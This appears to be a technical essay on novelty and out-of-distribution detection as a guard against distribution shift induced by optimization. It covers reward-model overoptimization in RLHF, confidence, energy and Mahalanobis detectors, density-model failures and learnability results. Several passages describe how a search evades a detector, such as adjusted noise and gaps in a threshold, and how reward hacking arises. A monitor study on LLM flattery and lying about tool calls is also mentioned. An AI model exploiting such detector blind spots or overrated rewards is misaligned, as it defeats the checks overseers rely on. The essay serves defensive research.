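# Novelty detection as a guard against distribution shift caused by optimization

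## What is a novelty detector meant to catch when a system optimizes?

Novelty detection distinguishes inputs that resemble a model's training data from inputs that do not. A classifier that sorts food photographs by dish will also assign a dish to a selfie. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives this as a case where the system should reject the input. A novelty detector provides a basis for rejection by scoring how unfamiliar each input is and flagging those whose score passes a threshold.

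The selfie is an accidental input. A harder case arises when a system searches for its own inputs. Many AI systems rely on a learned component, which is a model that engineers fitted to data. It might be a classifier, a reward model that scores a chatbot's answers, or a dynamics model that predicts the effect of a robot's next movement. The training distribution is the process that produced the data. An optimizer, such as a training run, a planner, or a procedure that generates many candidates and keeps the best, then looks for inputs, actions or behaviours that get a high score. The score is a proxy for a true objective that nobody can measure at every step.

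Suppose the true value of an input x is x − 0.1x³, the proxy is x, and all the training data lie between 0 and 1. On that range the proxy overstates the true value by at most 0.1, and by 0.025 on average if the data cover the range evenly, so it would pass any ordinary test on fresh data of the same kind. But if a search can choose any x from 0 to 10 to maximize the proxy, it returns x = 10, where the proxy is 10 and the true value is 10 − 100 = −90, an error of 100.

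A range check would have caught this. If a rule blocks every x above 1, the search returns x = 1, which has a true value of 0.9. But the rule also blocks better inputs, because it tests for missing evidence rather than harm. The true value keeps rising until x is about 1.83, where it reaches about 1.22, and every input between 1 and roughly 2.54 is better than x = 1.

A single number is easy to check. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), another survey, notes that traditional monitors apply simple rules to readings such as distance and speed, but struggle with raw signals such as pixels. In an image of pure static, every pixel is within its permitted range, and only the combination is unusual. Judging combinations requires a second learned model, which can also make errors.

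### Why a small average error settles so little

A low test error means that a model is accurate on inputs from the training distribution. An optimizer selects inputs because the model scores them highly, and a high score can reflect real quality or an overestimate. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who fits a model to measured proteins, then uses it to propose a sequence that should outperform all of them. The proposed sequence depends on the training data through the model, while the true relation between sequence and fitness stays fixed. The paper calls this feedback covariate shift. In standard covariate shift, the new inputs also have a different distribution, but they are independent of the training data. Optimizer-induced shift is the broader term for any difference between the training data and the inputs a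 system meets because the system, or a search over it, chose them.

Fannjiang and colleagues can still put valid error bars on such designs. Their method weights each data point by the ratio of its density under the design procedure to its density under the training distribution. Where the training density is zero, as at x = 10 in the example, the ratio is undefined. The method therefore works only within the training distribution's support, which is the set of inputs that distribution can produce, however rarely.

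A sharper result concerns reward learning. Lukas and five co-authors proved it in a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, and Lukas summarizes the paper in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. The result is about regret, which measures how far a policy (a rule for choosing actions) falls short of the best one under the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. It uses two limits, ε for the reward model's average error as a share of the reward's range, and L for regret. A data distribution counts as safe if, for every reward model with average error of at most ε on that distribution, any policy that is optimal for the model has regret below L.

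The first theorem shows that if the data give every combination of state and action some positive probability, then a small enough ε makes the distribution safe. But the required ε shrinks with the probability of the rarest combination, which is extremely low in any realistic problem.

With ε and L fixed, however, the result is negative. The data distribution is unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least L and the data rarely include the state-action pairs that policy visits. If those pairs make up one in a thousand training examples, a reward model could give them all the maximum reward, be exactly right everywhere else, and have an average error of at most 0.001. That is within a limit of 0.01, but the bad policy would be optimal under this model. More data from the same distribution may not help. If more than a hundred bad policies visit entirely separate parts of the state-action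 space, any distribution must put less than a hundredth of the data in at least one of those parts, so no distribution is safe at ε = 0.01.

The result extends to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of fitting a chatbot to human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and further training makes the chatbot favour answers with a high reward. Developers normally add a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the chatbot's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The negative result still holds with this penalty if, for every prompt, there is at least one truly bad answer that the original chatbot was sufficiently unlikely to give. Lukas's example is a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. Such answers hardly occur in the training data, so a reward model can overrate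 them while barely lowering its measured accuracy.

This is a worst-case analysis. One conceivable bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, however unlikely ordinary training is to produce it, and Lukas himself calls the results weak evidence about current methods. They still show which inputs a guard would have to block. If the average error is at most ε, an input with probability p can have an error as large as ε/p, so blocking every input below some floor on p would cap the error on the rest. A detector that flags only impossible inputs is too lenient, since the theorem for RLHF applies even where every answer has some positive probability. But there are so many possible answers that almost every one is very improbable, so a practical detector has to judge inputs by their similarity to the training data, on the assumption that a reward model's errors are similar on similar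 inputs.

### Unfamiliar in what way, and to which component?

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced a component's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. The literature distinguishes two kinds of shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between input and label stays the same. Semantic shift is the appearance of classes that were absent from training. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives an example of each. A vision system faces semantic shift when it encounters a bicycle for the first time, and a system moved to night-time conditions faces covariate shift, even if every object in view belongs to a known category.

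The worked example and the protein case are both covariate shift, since the true function never changes. Most research on OOD detection instead concerns shifts that introduce new categories because, as Yang and colleagues explain, engineers usually want a classifier to cope with new lighting or a new style and to decline only when the category itself is new. Much of the published record on detectors is therefore based on a different kind of novelty from the kind a search typically produces.

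"Out-of-distribution" is also meaningful only relative to a particular component. In RLHF, the reward model learns from answers the chatbot gave before reinforcement learning. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how, as training changes the chatbot, its answers stop resembling that data. The reward keeps rising while quality, as people judge it, stalls or drops, which is called overoptimization. These later answers are ordinary for the chatbot that produced them. A detector that measured how surprising the text was to the current chatbot would therefore not flag them, even though they are of a kind the reward model was not trained on.

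The gap between components can also be reversed. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) wanted to test safety monitors for large language models on failures that were new to the monitors. Off-the-shelf monitors have already trained on vast safety datasets, so the team trained its own on a dataset that left out certain failures, including extreme flattery and lies about failed tool calls. These failures were new to the monitor's safety training, but the underlying language model may well have seen similar text during pretraining. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) defines out-of-distribution samples relative to the model as well as the data.

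A learned reward can score unfamiliar answers without overrating them on average. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, against a learned reward and checking all 25,600 answers in each run against an answer key. The answers changed during training, and none had been used to calibrate the reward, yet the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps. The optimization pressure was modest, because in 57% of the training groups all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, which left the model almost nothing to learn from the reward. Still, a detector that stopped this run for novelty would have stopped it unnecessarily.

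### Scores, thresholds and what the rates hide

At a given threshold, a detector's false positive rate is the share of acceptable cases it flags, and its recall is the share of target cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Feng and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1% of safe, in-distribution conversations score above it, then measure recall on the failures.

Engineers can control the false positive rate in advance by setting aside some in-distribution cases for calibration and ranking each new case against them. The classical formula, as Magesh and colleagues describe it, adds one to the number of calibration cases that score at least as high as the new case, then divides by one more than the size of the calibration set. If 4 of 999 calibration cases score that high, the result is 5/1,000, or 0.005, and a detector with a 1% limit flags the new case. On average over possible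 calibration sets, in-distribution inputs will trigger false alarms at no more than the chosen rate. Recall has no such guarantee because, as Magesh and colleagues point out, nobody can promise a detection rate without some prior knowledge of the OOD inputs that might turn up, which is usually unavailable.

Even a detector with good error rates can create a lot of work. If 100 of a million inputs are harmful, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 90 of them and raises 9,999 false alarms.

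Researchers compare detectors without fixing a threshold by using the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector scores a random out-of-distribution case above a random in-distribution one. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) adopted the AUROC for this purpose in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, but cautioned that it is less suitable when one class is far rarer than the other. That caution applies to detecting harmful inputs, which are usually far rarer than harmless ones.

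### Monitor or penalty

A detector can serve as a monitor outside the objective. Yang and colleagues' survey gives the example of a driving system that issues a warning and hands control to the driver when a scene is too unusual for a safe decision. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), the detector triggers a fail-safe policy and passes the case to a person. For RLHF, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises developers to track, among other signals, answers that receive unusually high reward but only weak support from independent checks.

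The other use is as a penalty subtracted from the score that the optimizer maximizes. The KL term in RLHF works this way, as do penalties based on disagreement within an ensemble of models. Unlike a monitor's threshold, a penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the gain in the proxy. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.5 for every unit by which x exceeds 1 gives a penalized proxy of 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 at x = 10. This is well above the 1 it gives at x = 1, so the search still returns the disastrous input. With a penalty of 2 per unit, the penalized proxy at x = 10 is −8, and the search stays at x = 1. Engineers can't choose the right size from the training data alone, because the penalty is always zero on those data. A penalty also changes what the system pursues, because an agent that loses reward for every unfamiliar outcome has some reason to keep the world as it is, even where change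 would be an improvement.

### Four premises

Either use can prevent harm only if the harmful failures occur on unfamiliar inputs. In the worked example they do, since every negative value lies beyond x = 3.16. But a component can also be wrong about ordinary inputs within the training distribution, and a novelty detector can't catch those failures because the inputs aren't novel.

The detector also has to recognize the inputs in question. A participant in the forum discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* proposes a simple version of the guard. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it, is trained on a robot's training data, and the robot shuts down when too much of its sensor data compresses poorly. If a factory robot chases a dropped part through the emergency exit, the autoencoder fails to reconstruct the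 daylight and open sky, and the robot comes to a controlled stop. The reply in the same discussion is that a new machine on the factory floor, with an AI of its own, might look enough like the old machines to compress well, even though the robot never trained alongside another AI. Magesh and colleagues give a small mathematical example of the same failure. If a detector adds two scores, and a shift raises one by exactly as much as it lowers the other, the sum stays the same and the detector does no better than chance.

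The timing of the warning also matters. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) expresses the hope that anomaly detectors will one day catch proxy gaming and rogue AI systems, and calls for warnings "with substantial lead time". A classifier can reject a photograph before its output has any effect, but the robot's camera registers daylight only after the robot has gone through the door. A planner could check predicted states before it acts, but the dynamics model that predicts them may itself be unreliable in unfamiliar situations.

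The last premise is that the optimizer does not defeat the detector. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* discusses the concern that malicious actors will use machine learning to evade detection, but a search can also evade a detector without malice if it keeps whatever gets past. If the detector in the worked example blocks every x above 1 except those from 6.9 to 7, its recall on random inputs from 1 to 10 is about 99%. The search still returns x = 7, where the true value is −27.3.

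## What do detectors built from a trained classifier measure?

The novelty detector that takes the least work to add needs no second model. An image classifier already computes many numbers for each image it sorts, and many detectors turn some of them into a score for how unfamiliar the image is. Engineers can add such a score to a trained classifier without retraining it or using any examples of unfamiliar data.

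A detector built from a trained classifier can use two sets of numbers. The network's last hidden layer produces features, often hundreds or thousands, that summarize the image. The output layer combines the features into one number per class, called the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If a classifier for cats and dogs gives a logit of 2 for cat and 1 for dog, the probability of cat is e²/(e² + e¹), or 73%.

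### From logits and features to a score

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. It is the largest of the class probabilities, 73% in this case, and the detector flags an image when the score is low. The score measures how sure the classifier is about which of its known classes to choose.

The energy score uses the same logits but depends on their absolute size. It is based on log(exp f₁ + … + exp f_K), where f₁ to f_K are the logits for K classes, and a low value marks the image as unfamiliar. Logits of (2, 1) give 2.31 and logits of (12, 11) give 12.31, although the softmax probability of the top class is 73% in both cases. Energy therefore measures how strongly the image activates the known classes overall, regardless of which class has the highest logit.

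Mahalanobis distance instead uses the features to measure how far an image is from the nearest class average, relative to the usual spread within classes. The score is the smallest value of (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) over all classes, where z is the image's feature vector and μ is the average feature vector of a class. Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the training features vary within classes and how they vary together. For a feature that varies independently of the others, a displacement of 10 adds 100 to the score if the feature's standard deviation is 1, but adds only 1 if the standard deviation is 10.

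Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't use averages. It is the distance ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖ between an input's feature vector z and the k-th closest feature vector in the training set, so it is small when the classifier has trained on examples that it represents similarly to the input.

Outlier exposure changes the training rather than the score. Engineers collect a set of sample outliers and add a second term to the training loss:

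loss = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over training data + α × average of ℓ(f(x′), u) over outliers

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss, y is the correct label, and u is a target that gives every class the same probability, 1/K. The weight α sets how much the outliers count. After this training, low confidence partly indicates that an input resembles the outliers the engineers chose.

### Confidence far from the training data

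Multiplying the logits (2, 1) by 10 raises the probability of cat from 73% to 99.995%. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that moving an input far enough from the data has much the same effect in a large class of networks.

The proof concerns networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input x by a larger and larger number α moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't re-enter one it has left, and because there are finitely many, it must eventually stay in one. From then on each logit changes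 at a constant rate, so the lead of the fastest-growing class increases linearly with α and its probability approaches 100%.

This holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical linear parts in any region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very weak. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, does not help, because a larger α offsets it. The problem is specific to the architecture. Hein and colleagues also prove that a classifier whose output depends on distances to the training points gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes when an input is far from all of those points.

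To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues scaled images of random noise and found the smallest scaling factor α at which a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and between 8 and 28 for networks trained on three sets of colour images. The theorem applies only to an unbounded input space, and most of the scaled images had pixels above the maximum valid brightness. After the team clipped the pixel values to the valid range, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

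A search over physical designs or control signals can go many times further out than anything in the training data if nobody has set a limit, while an accidental input is unlikely to go that far. If the proxy is also a ReLU network, with a single linear output, that output changes at a constant rate along a straight line far from the data, so a search that finds a direction in which it rises can follow it indefinitely. A guard based on a classifier's confidence would not stop the search, because the confidence eventually approaches 100% along almost any such line. The energy score has the same weakness wherever the largest logit grows with distance. Mahalanobis distance is less vulnerable, because the features usually move away from the class averages as the input moves away from the data.

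### Information that the classifier never learned

Feature distances have a different weakness, which appears even close to the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier is trained only to tell its known classes apart, so the features it learns may not distinguish those classes from everything else.

In one experiment, a network trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, and its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

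Li and colleagues estimated how much of the error in larger networks comes from information missing from the features. They collected features from four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, for both ImageNet pictures and outliers. They then trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled examples of both kinds, which a real detector never gets, and tested it on new ones. They count the oracle's error (1 minus its AUROC) as irreducible, because the two sets of features look alike. This is an estimate rather than a strict limit, since a rule more flexible than a linear one might separate some of the remaining cases.

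A distance score can miss outliers even when the features contain the information needed to detect them, because irrelevant features also affect the distance. Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 main directions of variation, choosing the number that worked best on the outliers they wanted to detect. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that were best for one set of outliers made detection worse on others, so engineers can't choose them well without knowing which outliers they will encounter.

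Scores based on logits inherit the problem of overlapping features, and they also count uncertainty about the label as novelty. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a classifier's output should be uncertain. When Li and colleagues tested how well these scores separate such photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from categories outside the 1,000 in ImageNet, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Novel inputs can also get confident labels. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with the same confidence it had for real trucks.

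Across 14 image classifiers and three sets of outliers, a threshold on maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of ImageNet pictures also accepted 66.5% of the outliers. The method did worse with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution sentence pairs also accepted 95% to 96% of pairs drawn from image captions, a source absent from the model's training data. This is no better than flagging 5% of pairs at random.

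*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) provides independent evidence on the confusion between doubt and novelty. It tests 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet in a different way. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.91 when the familiar images were ones the classifier got right, but 0.68 when they were ones it got wrong. The AUROC for nearest-neighbour distance fell much less, from 0.89 to 0.84. A guard can tolerate some of this confusion, because a misclassified familiar image is often worth flagging too. Confident mistakes on unfamiliar images are more dangerous, and a confidence score misses them by construction.

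### Why the usual remedies leave the problem in place

One remedy is to train an ensemble of networks and treat their disagreement as a sign of novelty. Li and colleagues object that disagreement reflects a shortage of training data. With unlimited data on airplanes, cats and trucks, the members would all give the same answers, even though a dog would still be novel. They illustrate this with a Bayesian version of a single linear layer, which keeps a distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. As the training data grew, that distribution narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of an ordinary single model.

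The argument is more convincing for that linear layer than for large networks. Many large networks can fit the same training distribution perfectly and still behave differently outside it, so some disagreement could remain however much familiar data they are trained on. But they won't necessarily disagree on the inputs that matter. For example, if every member of the ensemble relies on features that dogs and cats share, they will all classify the dog as a cat.

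Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues tried, but not on handwritten digits, which looked little like the sample outliers. It also reduced the network's accuracy on familiar objects in altered images, such as those with blur or fog, by more than 10%, because it had trained the network to give low confidence over a wide range of inputs. This loss of accuracy is a serious drawback for guarding against optimizer-induced shift, which often consists of unusual versions of familiar things.

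Adding an explicit class for "anything else" has a similar limit. The team trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network rejected bottles and cans but did not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

Larger models trained on more data learn more features, and Li and colleagues agree that this generally helps, but progress on hard cases is slow. The largest model they tested, a vision network pretrained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD. With a maximum softmax probability threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images, this model also accepted 56% of the ImageNet-OOD images, compared with 77% for a standard ResNet-50.

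Some of the gain may also come from making the outliers more familiar to the model. Detection improved sharply in models whose pretraining data included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD pictures come. Developers who know roughly what outliers to expect can deliberately include similar data in pretraining, but a search may produce inputs that are unlike anything in any collection.

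### What learnability theory proves

The work above concerns detectors that researchers have already built, while learnability theory concerns what any detector could achieve. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers algorithms that learn only from samples of a familiar distribution and are tested on a mixture of that distribution and an unfamiliar one. Detection is learnable for a family of such pairs of distributions if a single algorithm, given enough familiar samples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error on every pair in the family.

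Detection is not learnable without restrictions on the pairs of distributions. Overlap makes detection hard because the same input could come from either distribution. Fang and colleagues show that detection can remain unlearnable even if the two distributions never overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends this result to detectors of any complexity. The difficulty is that infinitely many pairs fit any finite sample. An input between two training examples might be a familiar case missing from the sample or an unfamiliar one, and there is no way to tell which from the sample.

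Detection becomes learnable under further assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish cases where a sample size fixed in advance is enough for every pair of distributions from cases where the number of samples needed depends on the pair.

| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar data | Learnable with enough samples? | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No | No |
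| A gap of known width separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one of them varies smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| As in the previous row, and the familiar data have a probability density | Yes | No |

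If there is a gap, so that every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from the familiar region, then any input within τ of a training example must be acceptable. The detector accepts those inputs and flags the rest. With few training examples it raises many false alarms, but these become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region. As long as the gap exists, the detector never accepts an unfamiliar input, even one that a search has picked out.

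In practice, somebody has to supply τ. In the earlier worked example, where the search raises x as far as the detector allows, the training data end at x = 1 and harm begins just above x = 3.16. If the detector only has to catch harmful inputs, the gap is about 2.16. With the same training data, a detector that accepts everything within 2 of the data would stop the search at x = 3, where the true value is still 0.3, while one that accepts everything within 3 would allow x = 4, where the true value is −2.4.

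Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect a universal detector, and that different situations need different algorithms. Their theory does support detection when unfamiliar images differ clearly from the training images in both content and style. For fully connected networks, they find that if familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that the result offers little practical reassurance.

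### What the benchmarks show

Garov and Chaudhuri note that existing OOD detection methods still perform reasonably well on many benchmarks. They suggest that real data may have helpful properties, such as a gap, that a worst-case theorem does not account for. The cases that arise in practice may also be average ones rather than the worst.

The standard benchmark is OpenOOD, which pairs each training set with several sets of outliers. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, describes near-OOD data as new classes that resemble the known ones in meaning, and far-OOD data as images with substantially different content or from a different domain. Recent scores are much higher on far-OOD data. For a detector based on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.84 on NINCO, a near-OOD set, and 0.97 on Textures,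 a far-OOD set, with ImageNet as the familiar data. With CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten categories, as the familiar data, the AUROC was 0.92 on the similar photographs of CIFAR-100 and 1.00 on handwritten digits.

These scores are good, particularly for far-OOD data, but they may not hold for another system. Krumpl and colleagues found that near-OOD data were the hardest for their 21 detectors and that no detector was best on every version of the network. The pairing of detector and training method accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. Average AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the original ResNet-50, and then declined slightly.

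A larger limitation of OpenOOD is that its outliers are fixed. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes how the benchmark defines both its near and far datasets in advance. No search chose those images because a classifier scored them highly or because a detector missed them. Even at an AUROC of 0.97, a detector rates some outliers as more familiar than some ordinary images, and a search needs to find only one such outlier.

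Hein and colleagues found that the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier separated photographs from random noise with an AUROC of 0.827. They then used a search to adjust each noise image, by up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the classifier as confident as possible. The adjusted images still looked like noise, but the AUROC fell to 0.035, which means the classifier was nearly always more confident about the noise than about a real photograph.

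Training the classifier to be unsure about random noise, a form of outlier exposure, raised the AUROC to 1.000 on ordinary noise but left it at 0.032 on noise that the search had adjusted. The AUROC on adjusted noise rose to 0.999 only when the team included such a search in training. The same network had an AUROC of 0.512 against a search that altered real photographs to fool the classifier.

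## Why do density models rate strange inputs as likely?

A density model trains on inputs alone, without labels, and gives any input x a density p(x), a probability per unit of volume. Unlike a detector built from a classifier, it doesn't depend on features learned for another task. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed using such a model to flag any input with a low density. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) describes the usual threshold, set so that most of the distribution, such as 95%, lies above it. By 2018, deep generative models could produce convincing images, and the densities they learned seemed ready to use for novelty detection.

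### House numbers that outscore the training photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea on three kinds of model. A PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the predicted probabilities together. A variational autoencoder generates an image from a short code and gives an approximate density. Glow is a normalizing flow, a network that reversibly turns an image x into a list of numbers z of the same length. Training makes these lists resemble samples from a Gaussian. The log density of an image under Glow is

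log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

where the last term, the volume term, corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around x.

The team trained all three on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle photographs, and then scored photographs of house numbers from a dataset called SVHN. Every model gave the house numbers a higher likelihood, meaning a higher density under the model, than new CIFAR-10 photographs. Likelihoods are usually reported in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Glow averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.389 on house numbers, a gap of about 3,300 bits per image, since each image has 3,072 values. A Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small grey clothing pictures, averaged 2.958 on new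 clothing and 1.833 on handwritten digits. In both cases, an alarm that flags low-density inputs would do worse than chance.

Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several possible causes. The volume term seemed the most likely cause because it was higher for house numbers, but a version of Glow with the same volume term for every image failed in the same way. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models hardly changed the result. The gap in likelihood was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. A Glow model trained on house numbers correctly gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood, so the failure occurs in only one direction. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihoods, averaging 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

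Their own explanation is variance. They approximate the log density by a quadratic around the average image, which is roughly the same for both datasets. The house numbers' advantage in average log density is then

½ Tr[H (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)]

where H contains the second derivatives of the log density at the average image and each Σ is a dataset's covariance matrix. For the constant-volume version of Glow, the curvature is negative whatever weights the network has learned, so the dataset with less variance gets the higher density. Summed over all pixels, the variances of the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10.

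A Gaussian assigns a higher average log density to data with the same mean but a smaller variance than to its own samples. If the Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1, data with mean 0 and variance s² have an average log density of −0.92 − s²/2. This is −1.42 for the Gaussian's own samples and −1.04 for data with a variance of 0.25. The difference is 0.375 nats per dimension, or 1,152 nats over 3,072 independent dimensions.

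If the variance account is right, moving every pixel closer to mid-grey should raise the likelihood of an image. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this, and the likelihood of both datasets rose. But they acknowledge that their quadratic approximation is crude, and their exact calculation covers only constant-volume flows.

### The densest point can be one that never occurs

In high dimensions, a point can have the highest density even though samples almost never fall near it. For example, each coordinate of a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density at distance r from the origin is a constant minus r²/2, so it is highest at the origin. But a sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates that average 1 each, so it is close to 1,000. A typical sample is therefore about 31.6 from the origin, where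 the log density is 500 nats lower than at the origin. Nearly all samples lie at distances between 29 and 34. Samples rarely fall near the origin because the region around it has almost no volume, and the chance that one falls within 20 of it is less than 1 in 10⁶⁸.

The shell where nearly all samples fall is called the typical set. Formally, it contains the inputs for which −log p(x) is within a small ε of its average, the distribution's entropy.

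A low-density alarm flags points far outside the shell, but it passes the origin and everything else the shell encloses. An input may never land in that region by accident, but an optimizer will go there if density is part of its objective. If engineers add the log density to the proxy to reward familiarity, the search gains about 500 nats by moving from the training data to the origin. A controller rewarded for reaching dense states would have the same problem, and a search over images would tend towards a blank picture.

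*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that this also explains the house numbers. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number, even though it assigns house numbers a higher density than the photographs it trained on.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh raise a more basic objection, which applies even in one dimension and to a perfect model. Density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on the coordinates that describe the input. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1, so 0.1 looks like the anomaly. Suppose an instrument records y = x² instead. No information is lost, because each y comes from exactly one x, but every y has density 1, so neither point looks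 more anomalous. If the instrument records x⁴, the original ranking reverses, because the density becomes 1/(2x²), which is 50 at x = 0.1 and 0.62 at x = 0.9.

Changing coordinates divides the density at each point by the factor by which the change stretches volume there. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change can put the points in almost any order of density. Another kind of change can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality has the same weakness because it is a function of density.

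They illustrate the problem with a picture in which nearly all pixels are close to black, a few are white, and a few are one shade of dark grey. The white pixels stand out to the eye, but they occupy such a small volume of colour space that their density equals that of the black pixels. A perfect density model would therefore flag only the dark grey ones. Text has a similar problem because perplexity, a rescaled likelihood, depends on how words are split into tokens.

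Using a density threshold to detect anomalies therefore involves an implicit assumption about how the anomalies are distributed. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that likelihood is the best possible detector if the out-of-distribution data are uniform. But data that are uniform in one set of coordinates may not be uniform in another, and the inputs that an optimizer selects are unlikely to be uniform in either.

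The coordinate problem does not affect all anomalies. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, note that a point outside the support has zero density in every coordinate system. If all anomalies were outside the support, a perfect model would detect them all. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that this condition holds for real images, because adding even slight Gaussian noise to a set of photographs gives every possible image some density.

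### Is the model wrong, or is density the wrong score?

Better models should fix the detector if the models are at fault, but they won't if density is the wrong score. Much of the evidence comes from studies of what affects the likelihood that a trained model assigns to an input.

In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) argue that likelihood depends mainly on how simple an image is. They measured an image's complexity by its size after lossless compression. Across 12 datasets, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. They also simplified images of random noise by averaging larger and larger blocks of pixels, until each image was a single colour, and the likelihood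 rose steadily. Compressed size alone was about as bad as Glow at detecting house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.077 against 0.083.

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect in DNA. They trained a model on sequences from known classes of bacteria, and its likelihoods separated these from classes absent from the training data with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of G and C letters in a sequence, which can be similar in familiar and unfamiliar bacteria. The paper calls such properties background statistics, as opposed to the patterns that distinguish one group of bacteria from another.

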